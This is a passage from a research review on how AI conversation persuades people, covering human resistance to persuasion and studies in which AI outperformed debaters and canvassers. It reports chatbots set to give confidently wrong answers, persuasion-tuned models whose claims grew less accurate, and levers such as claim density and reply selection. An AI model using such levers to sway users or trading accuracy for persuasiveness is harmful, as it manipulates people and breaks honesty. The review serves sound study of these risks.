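The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point, a figure calculated by subtraction. Everyone read the same list, whatever theory they had described, while the AI could respond to each person's theory. But the AI was also trying to persuade people, and the list only gave them information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replying. The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did in either experiment.

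Hardly anything was known about the gunman after the attack on Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and logic than it had in earlier conversations about famous conspiracy theories. It more often asked people what evidence would change their minds, urged caution while so much was unknown, or recommended reliable sources. Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments that identified facts as the key ingredient in debunking older theories, but facts aren't always necessary. In *Just the Facts*, a 2026 study of conversations in which the AI had to avoid evidence and reasoning, one participant's belief that the moon landing was a hoax fell from 83 to 39.

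In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the persuasive conversation, compared with three from the chat about pets and none from the list. Costello and colleagues counted all the dropouts as not having changed their minds. Under the worst assumptions about the dropouts, the experiment was too small to confirm that the conversation worked better than the list, although its advantage over the chat about pets mostly remained.

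### Supplying arguments or drawing them out

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether people are persuaded more deeply when they have to make the opposing case themselves. They assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a political issue. Most argued with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

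Among people who argued for their own view, those who talked to the AI moved 0.43 SD further towards the opposing view than those who wrote essays. This is unsurprising, since nobody challenged the essay writers. Among people who argued against their own view, talking to the AI moved them no further than writing an essay did. The AI was defending what they already believed, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that its eloquence discouraged them from reconsidering.

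Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are weak because so few participants wrote essays. The 469 people who talked to the AI provide better evidence. Those who heard the opposing arguments from the AI changed their stance 0.20 SD more than those who came up with the arguments themselves. About 17% of the second group never argued against their own view, which may have reduced that group's average change. Even so, the result is consistent with the weak results for motivational interviewing, and together they suggest that people change their minds more in a short exchange with an AI when it supplies the reasons.

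### Why the studies disagree

Four of these studies compared an AI conversation with something to read.

| Study | Model | Conversation | Text | Advantage of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 7 turns on average | 200-word message | 2.9 and 3.6 pp |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | 6 turns | One generic message | None clear |
| Walter | GPT-4o | Short chat | Ten arguments | None clear |
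| Costello and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 5 rounds | 15 facts | 5.6 and 6.5 points |

The amount of material probably explains part of the disagreement. A nine-minute conversation has room for far more than 200 words, so the levers study did not separate the benefit of replying from the benefit of saying more. In Walter's study, the text had more material than the conversations. It contained all ten arguments, while a typical AI conversation used only four and a typical human conversation used two. The text did at least as well as the conversations.

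A rough calculation suggests that the conversations in the levers study had advantages over the message beyond the number of claims they contained. Styles of conversation with more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points per claim. At that rate, a conversation would need roughly ten more claims than the message to gain three points, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. The rate is only a correlation, however, and some models made many more claims than others. Costello and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since 15 facts did little to persuade people whose theories the facts may not have addressed.

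More arguments may even be a disadvantage. In Walter's AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. Walter thinks the AI's extra arguments contained little that people didn't already know. The AI may also have argued longest with the people who were hardest to persuade.

Conversation length is a less convincing explanation. Participants in Argyle and colleagues' experiments may have had too little conversation, since their exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, compared with nine in the levers study. But Costello and colleagues found a clear advantage in conversations that averaged 6.9 minutes, and three extra minutes made no apparent difference to the results of canvassers who used a video.

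The strength of the model can't fully explain the differing results either, because a conversation with GPT-4o was more persuasive than a written message in the levers study but not in Walter's. Newer models are now stronger than all of those in the table. A stronger model might make better use of the chance to reply, but it might also write a better message.

The topic may matter more. Both studies that found no advantage asked Americans about immigration, many of whom had probably heard the main arguments before. The levers study covered a wide range of UK issues, and Costello and colleagues let people state their beliefs in their own words. A conversation is presumably most useful when the persuader can't guess in advance what the target thinks. No study has tested this by varying only the topic.

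Finally, the smaller studies could have missed a real difference. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect gaps of about 1.5 to 2 pp between methods. If conversation had been about 50% more persuasive than a message, as in the levers study, the gap would have been between 1.25 and 2 pp, because their effects were smaller than that study's. Walter had fewer than 300 people in each group. Neither study's results lean towards conversation, which is some evidence against a large advantage. But the levers study was far bigger and found the same pattern with two models, so it is the better guide to whether an AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. It is still unclear whether conversation would also be more persuasive than a message with as much content.

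## How mental effort affects the ability to resist

When Maya tells Tom that everyone else in the family has already signed up, he can resist by asking who signed up and when, remembering that his sister exaggerates, or deciding that other people's donations are no reason for him to make one. All of these take some thought. Psychologists call this kind of resistance counterarguing, whether people say their objections aloud or only think them.

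Counterarguing needs both motivation and ability. Tom won't bother if £20 a month means nothing to him. He can't do it well if he is exhausted, is cooking dinner at the same time, or knows nothing about how charities work. Thinking harder seems to make people harder to persuade only when the persuader has a weak case, and tends to make them easier to persuade when the case is strong.

### The elaboration likelihood model

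Much of the research on this uses the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986. Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the substance of a message. It varies by degree, and the model describes a "route" to persuasion at each end of the scale. On the central route, people examine the arguments, and their attitude depends on whether their own thoughts in response are mostly favourable. On the peripheral route, they give the arguments little thought and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many reasons she gives. Tom is on the central route if he reads the charity's accounts before deciding, and on the peripheral route if he signs up because Maya is usually right about such things.

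Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the difference with a proposal that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told some students that the exam might start the following year and others that it was ten years away. They also varied the quality of the arguments and attributed them to either an expert commission or a high school class. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who might have to take the exam, while the source had more effect on those who would have left before it began.

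The model also predicts that attitudes people form through careful thought will last longer, stand up better to later attacks and guide behaviour more reliably, because people have connected them to other things they know. If so, the effect of persuading someone by exhausting or distracting them should soon fade.

Critics complain that the model is hard to refute because the same feature can play several roles. A speaker's expertise, for example, can be a shortcut, a reason to pay attention, or evidence in its own right, so almost any result can be made to fit. Another weakness is the way researchers choose their arguments. They usually test a batch in advance and call an argument "strong" if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, so a strong argument doesn't have to be sound. If Tom has no way to check Maya's story about the family, it may look strong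 to him however hard he thinks.

### Distraction

Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby (1964) played members of American college fraternities a speech attacking fraternities. Some members watched a film of the speaker. Others heard the same speech while watching an amusing film about a painter. Festinger and Maccoby expected fraternity members to argue silently with the speaker, and thought the painter film would distract them from doing so. Members who watched the painter film ended up more critical of fraternities than those who watched the speaker. Students outside fraternities, who had less reason to argue, reacted in much the same way to both versions.

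The funny film may instead have put people in a good mood, or people may have justified the extra effort of following the speech by deciding that they agreed with it. Either explanation implies that distraction should make a message more persuasive whether its arguments are strong or weak, so Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock (1976) also varied the quality of the arguments. Their participants listened to a recorded case for raising their own university's tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed more often for some students than for others.

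| | Little distraction | Heavy distraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak arguments** | Students think of objections, so the message persuades them less | Students think of fewer objections, so the message persuades them more |
| **Strong arguments** | Students think of reasons to agree, so the message persuades them more | Students think of fewer reasons to agree, so the message persuades them less |

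Distraction made the weak argument more persuasive and the strong one less persuasive. Neither a good mood nor justified effort would predict both effects. The best explanation is that distraction interrupts whatever thoughts people would otherwise have had. If Tom is cooking while Maya talks, he is more likely to miss both the hole in her story about the family and her good point that he can cancel whenever he likes.

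Mental effort makes people more sensitive to the quality of what they hear, at least as far as they can judge it, rather than simply protecting them from persuasion. A persuader therefore has a reason to keep people busy when the argument is bad and to seek their full attention when it is good.

### Tiredness and self-control

Distraction uses up attention during the message. According to a more ambitious theory, ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If counterarguing takes self-control, people who have just resisted a temptation or followed a tedious rule should be easier to persuade.

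Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann (2007) asked students to cross out the letter "e" in a text. Some then had to switch to complicated rules about which letters to leave alone, which meant overriding the habit they had just formed. Everyone then read either strong or weak arguments for a policy that students tend to oppose. Students who had done the easy task found the strong arguments more convincing than the weak ones. Those who had done the hard task responded to both in much the same way, mainly because they viewed the weak ones more favorably than the easy-task group did. Melissa Burkley (2008) found that people with depleted self-control gave in more readily to a persuasive message, and that people who had resisted a message then did worse on a task requiring self-control.

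These results matched the distraction experiments, but large replications have since found little support for the theory behind them. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated 23 laboratories, which tested 2,141 people using a computer version of the letter task. The hard version reduced later self-control by 0.04 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of the theory objected that the computer version had skipped the stage in which people form the habit. Kathleen Vohs, one of those defenders, then led a second project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, which found an effect of 0.06 SD that was not statistically significant. When her team put back the participants they had excluded, the effect was 0.08 SD and barely significant.

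Neither project measured persuasion, so they don't directly refute Wheeler's or Burkley's findings. But if a few minutes of hard work barely affects self-control, it seems unlikely to noticeably weaken people's resistance to an argument. The earlier studies were small, and relying on them would be unwise until someone repeats them on a large scale.

Losing a night's sleep is a much heavier burden. Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) had 88 people work on computer tasks in a laboratory, and warned them repeatedly that pressing the Escape key would destroy important data. Half then slept, and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each person to sign a statement that falsely accused them of pressing the key. Half of the sleep-deprived participants signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. After a second request, the totals rose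 to 68% and 39%.

This is a large difference, but it comes from one fairly small experiment. People can also sign a statement without believing it. Some participants may have signed because they wanted to go home, and sleep-deprived people would have wanted that more. Whether the signer believes the statement hardly matters to a police interrogator or a high-pressure salesperson, who needs only the signature.

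The failure of ego depletion does not undermine the finding about distraction, which does not depend on a limited store of energy. People watching for an X have less attention for the message at that moment, whatever they were doing ten minutes earlier. Severe tiredness plausibly weakens resistance too, but there is little reason to worry about someone who has merely had a demanding afternoon.

### Arguing back at an AI

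Even people who are rested and undistracted may not bother to object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which this happened because of what people believed about their conversation partner. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to another participant and others that they were talking to a chatbot. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite view.

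People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this is because people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said an AI could not really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded.

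Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants read a one-way message that they couldn't answer. The first result is the most informative because it counts against two other explanations: that people argue with other humans to avoid losing face, and that they trust a machine to be impartial. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded still knew it was a machine, yet they argued with it more. However, being told this could also have made the AI seem less sure of its facts, which would be another reason to challenge it.

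Other evidence on how people's beliefs about their partner affect persuasion is mixed. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), reported in the magazine Reason, participants agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. However, participants judged for themselves who they were debating, and some may have decided that an opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. People may care less about winning an argument over morning exercise than about defending a conspiracy theory, so believing that their partner is an AI could matter in one case and not the other.

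People who argue less may still be thinking just as much. According to Tomaino, arguing entrenches people because it makes them come up with reasons for what they already believe. Someone who stops defending their position may give the other side a fairer hearing. The topic in these experiments was what time of day to exercise, which has no correct answer, so the results can't show whether people who argued less also became worse at judging what they heard.

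### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator, because the person stops judging the answer and treats the AI's judgement as their own. Researchers can measure this using puzzles with right answers.

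Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot. Unknown to them, the researchers had set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

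In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

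The 80% figure probably overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot made the mistakes that people tend to make by themselves, so many who followed it would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is still substantial, especially as the average includes people who never consulted the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave then varied participants' ability and motivation. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

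| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback had the effect the elaboration likelihood model would predict. People rejected more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they became more discerning, not just more suspicious. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately, and feedback may explain much of the improvement because it revealed that the chatbot was unreliable. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers.

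The effect of time pressure is less clear. It didn't make people more likely to follow wrong answers, but they followed fewer right ones. This would fit with their being less able to tell good advice from bad, but the difference between the change for right answers and the change for wrong ones was not statistically significant. Time pressure mainly made people worse at the puzzles, with or without help. On a puzzle where nobody could use the chatbot, it cut the share of correct answers from 47% to 33%.

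People can also avoid being misled by admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice from an AI made people less willing to admit this, even when they earned money for accuracy. The study used questions designed to make the AI nearly always wrong, so it is unclear whether people would be as reluctant with an AI that is usually right, as today's systems are on most everyday questions.

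These studies are about advice, so their numbers do not apply directly to persuasion. People have little attachment to the view that a ball costs 10 cents. They asked the chatbot for help because they wanted an answer, whereas someone who hears an argument against their politics already has an answer and some wish to keep it. The results are more relevant when people ask an AI about something on which they have no settled view, such as which pension to choose.

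### People who enjoy thinking

Some people like effortful thought more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people with more of this trait will respond more to the quality of arguments. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, didn't find this pattern, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) did after revising the materials.

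Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, studied need for cognition in repeated conversations with AI. In their Talk2AI study, 770 Italian adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. According to *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), each conversation lasted ten turns and the models were told to keep their replies to about 100 words. On-screen cards encouraged participants to ask for more detail, give counterarguments or question whether the AI was sure.

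People who trusted AI more reported the largest changes of opinion. More agreeable or extraverted people also tended to report more change, as did those with a higher need for cognition. The last result is surprising if thinking protects people against persuasion. It fits the elaboration likelihood model if the AI's arguments were good, since people who enjoy thinking would have taken in more of them. But the study did not vary the quality of the arguments, and not all of them were good. An automated classifier found logical fallacies in 14.5% of the AI's messages and 17% of the participants' own.

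A simpler explanation is possible because participants themselves rated how much the conversation had changed their views. People who enjoy thinking may be quicker to notice, or to say, that they have reconsidered something. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating these ratings as a sense of having been influenced, not as evidence of a lasting change in belief. Participants' ratings of the strength of their original arguments stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. The study had no control group, and the final data included only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered. The paper's title claims that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people, which is more than this evidence supports.

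In the puzzle experiments, need for cognition did appear to help. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with more of it consulted the chatbot less and gave more correct answers when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, however, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. Enjoying thinking may therefore protect people mostly by making them work things out before they ask. They don't have that option in a conversation with a persuader, who presents arguments whether or not they ask for them.

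### Whether fast replies leave too little time to object

An AI can write several paragraphs in the time a person takes to start a sentence. If people can't consider each point before the next one arrives, speed might work like the flashing X. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their comparison of AI with human persuaders, and their figures allow a rough check.

Their persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in each:

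14 × 60 ÷ 37 ≈ 23 seconds per claim

Those 23 seconds include reading time. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words, which would take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That leaves six minutes for writing replies and considering what the AI said, or about 10 seconds per claim. When the researchers slowed the AI to human writing speed and limited its replies to human length, it made only about 12 claims. The same calculation then gives 70 seconds per claim, or 63 after reading. These figures are approximate because the 14-minute conversation length is the median for all persuasive conversations in the main experiments, including those with humans.

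Ten seconds is not long to find a flaw in a statistic about housing, and few participants can have weighed all 37 claims. But they could have spent far longer on each reply, however fast the AI wrote, because they took strict turns with it and the software ended a conversation only if someone was inactive for four minutes. They were probably limited less by time than by how much effort they wanted to make or how much text they could keep in mind at once.

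Lack of time also can't be the whole reason AI is persuasive, since people change their minds even when they have plenty of time to object. In the levers study, conversations averaged nine minutes and 5.6 claims, or about 96 seconds per claim, and the AI still moved people by nine points or more. The two studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

The elaboration likelihood model also suggests that if AI persuades by overwhelming people's scrutiny, its effects should fade faster than those of slower human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect months later as the humans did. This counts against the idea that speed works mainly by preventing objections, although so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

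Prior knowledge, which should make objecting easier, made only a modest difference. The AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Apart from any effect of the extra time, slowing the AI down may have made people argue with it more by making it seem more human. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. If Tomaino is right that people argue more with partners they take to be human, this may explain some of the slowed AI's lost persuasiveness. Researchers could find out by counting the objections in the transcripts.

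### Preparing objections in advance

People can do some of the mental work of resisting before a conversation begins. Jonathan Freedman and David Sears (1965) warned high school students that they would hear a talk on why teenagers shouldn't drive. Students warned ten minutes beforehand resisted the talk more than those warned just before it began, presumably because they had time to think of objections. Such warnings, known as forewarning, do more for people who care about the topic, since others have little reason to use the time.

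Inoculation goes further by supplying some of the objections. In the early 1960s William McGuire compared beliefs that nobody challenges to a body never exposed to a virus. His examples were health truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal. Most people accepted them completely but had never needed to defend them, so they lacked both the motivation and the practice to do so.

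McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) had some students read arguments for a truism and others read a few arguments against it, along with refutations. Two days later, the students read a stronger attack. Among students who had read neither, agreement fell from about 13 to about 7 on a 15-point scale. The supporting arguments helped very little, but agreement was still about 10 among students who had read the weaker attacks and refutations. In a companion experiment, refutations helped even when the later attack used different arguments, which suggests that students weren't relying only on the answers they had read. Seeing the belief attacked may have shown them that it needed defending and motivated them to come up with their own answers.

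Inoculation can protect false beliefs as easily as true ones. Maya could tell Tom, "Your friends will say that charities waste money, but they only say that because they don't want to give," and he might then dismiss a fair objection from a friend. A manipulator who reaches someone first can use inoculation to make later correction harder.

There is little direct evidence on whether inoculation works against a persuasive AI. McGuire's students read a fixed essay, which could not respond to their objections. An AI can answer a prepared objection as soon as someone raises it, and may have a better answer than the person expects. Inoculation might therefore protect people less in a conversation than it did against an essay. People would also find it harder to prepare for an AI that could choose from dozens of arguments.

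Forewarning has slightly more support, since people were less persuaded when a notice told them that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. A notice that only identifies the chatbot as an AI may not help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Tomaino's results suggest that in a conversation such a label could even lower people's resistance by convincing them that arguing is pointless. A more useful notice would say what the AI is trying to achieve. It might also help to tell people that the AI can change its position, if that is true.

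Reminding people to question the AI might also help. Talk2AI used cards to do this, but everyone in the study saw them, so their effect is unknown. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also leaves open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would make them more willing to suspend judgement.

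## How the amount of information explains AI's advantage over skilled people

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, most likely because they put far more information into each conversation. When researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the best human persuaders.

Most of the evidence comes from two large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. The levers study compared AI systems with one another to find out what makes them persuasive, and the contest study then compared AI with people.

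### What makes an AI more persuasive

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. (The manuscript calls the responses "participants"; the number of people comes from notes on the published article.) On average, a conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much various changes to the AI added to its effect.

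| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 pp |
| Sending the reply with the largest predicted shift (open-source Llama models) | 2.3 pp |
| Sending the reply with the largest predicted shift (commercial models) | 0.6 pp |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 pp (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
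| Personalisation | 0.4 pp |

The effect of computing power was clearest among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, which each developer post-trains differently, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

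In a direct comparison, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points less persuasive than the later March version. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. A developer's choices in post-training can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which Hackenburg and colleagues estimate would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders can't tell which choice made the difference.

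Choosing the reply with the largest predicted shift in opinion was the only one of the two methods of post-training for persuasion that clearly helped. It made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. People with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI without using a commercial model and its safeguards. The method did less for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

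Personalisation had little effect. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to choose between replies. None of these methods added more than one point.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts. The most persuasive prompt was to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best prompt beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, and moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's moral values) did worse than it. These strategies might work better for people than for AI, for example if an AI's empathy seems false.

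### Claim density

Most of the successful changes increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions of the AI tested, and 75% among commercial models.

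The amount of information can't explain everything, however. Choosing the reply with the largest predicted shift made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims to their conversations. At the study's rate of about 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or wording.

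The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings largely matched those of professionals. But telling the March version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, the same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%. The March version of GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the August one.

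Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. The loss of accuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims, and it doesn't follow that the inaccurate ones persuade anyone.

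The researchers suggested from these results that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce information as quickly. The levers study could not test this because it had no human persuaders.

### Earlier contests between AI and people

Until recently, studies suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The estimated difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

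The results behind that average vary widely between studies and come from an earlier period. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of the comparisons used models as old as GPT-3. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that newer studies find AI ahead because they test the latest models in live conversation. This is plausible, and when Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But 12 results are too few to separate the effects of all three reliably.

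Debating produced a similar result. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the larger models in the levers study, won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. The judges were choosing a winner, so the win rate doesn't measure whether the debates changed their minds.

One study in the meta-analysis did find AI more persuasive than people who had money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers. Most chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

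Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. Most of the difference came from wrong answers, which Claude got people to choose 45.7% of the time and human persuaders 35.4%. Right answers left less room for a difference, since people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of questions correct.

Claude's lead also started at 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. People seem to have grown wary after catching it arguing for a wrong answer, though they did not react this way to human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment. By 2025, some models could be more persuasive than ordinary people who were trying to win, but nobody had shown that they could be more persuasive than experts.

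### Champions and professionals

The contest study gave human persuaders a much better chance. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 targets had a total of 18,978 conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies.

The human persuaders came from four groups:

- **Random laypeople.** These 132 people came from Prolific and earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
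- **Selected laypeople.** The researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade others. The best 87 joined the main study.
- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued for, and did about eight hours of paid research.
- **Professional canvassers.** These 19 fundraisers had typically had around 10,000 conversations with members of the public during their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the policies a week in advance.

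Persuaders in every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their persuasiveness relative to the AI.

The AI persuaders were commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the fact-based prompt that had worked best in the levers study. They were clearly more persuasive than every human group.

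| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Skill and preparation seem to matter, since the debaters had almost twice the effect of the random laypeople. But the AI had a larger effect than any group of people and was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the targets who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

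Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any individual was more persuasive than the AI. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average, because a few lucky conversations can make someone look exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

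The human persuaders' choice of style also doesn't seem to explain why they were less persuasive than AI. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the target's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones. But persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have told stories when they expected facts to fail.

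### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the person they were trying to persuade. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

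The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Yet their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because here the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment.)

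Eight hours is not long, and the debaters might have improved further with months of practice. But they already had an average of nearly nine years' experience in competitive debating. The coaching showed them exactly what their opponent was doing, so they could copy its strategy, though they still couldn't match its speed.

### Real donations

Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 targets talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI that discussed something unrelated, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

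Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from persuading donors to give more.

Claude was instructed to explain what donations achieve in practice, which fits the idea that information is powerful. But this experiment can't show that the amount of information made the difference, because it didn't include an AI that gave less. Targets also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people plan how to act, although Claude was instructed to focus on the impact of donations. But people who have just been persuaded may give their partner high marks for everything.

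The result may not apply to every kind of action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers added a slowed-down AI to the experiment with the coached debaters to test whether this difference explained the AI's lead.

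Adding a delay was easy. The software made targets wait about 92 seconds for each reply. Controlling length was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers gave the AI a new target length:

ℓ = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average reply length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose the debaters average 50 words and the AI has averaged 60 in the first half of its conversations. Its target for the second half would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring its overall average down to 50. The slowed-down AI actually averaged 55 words per reply.

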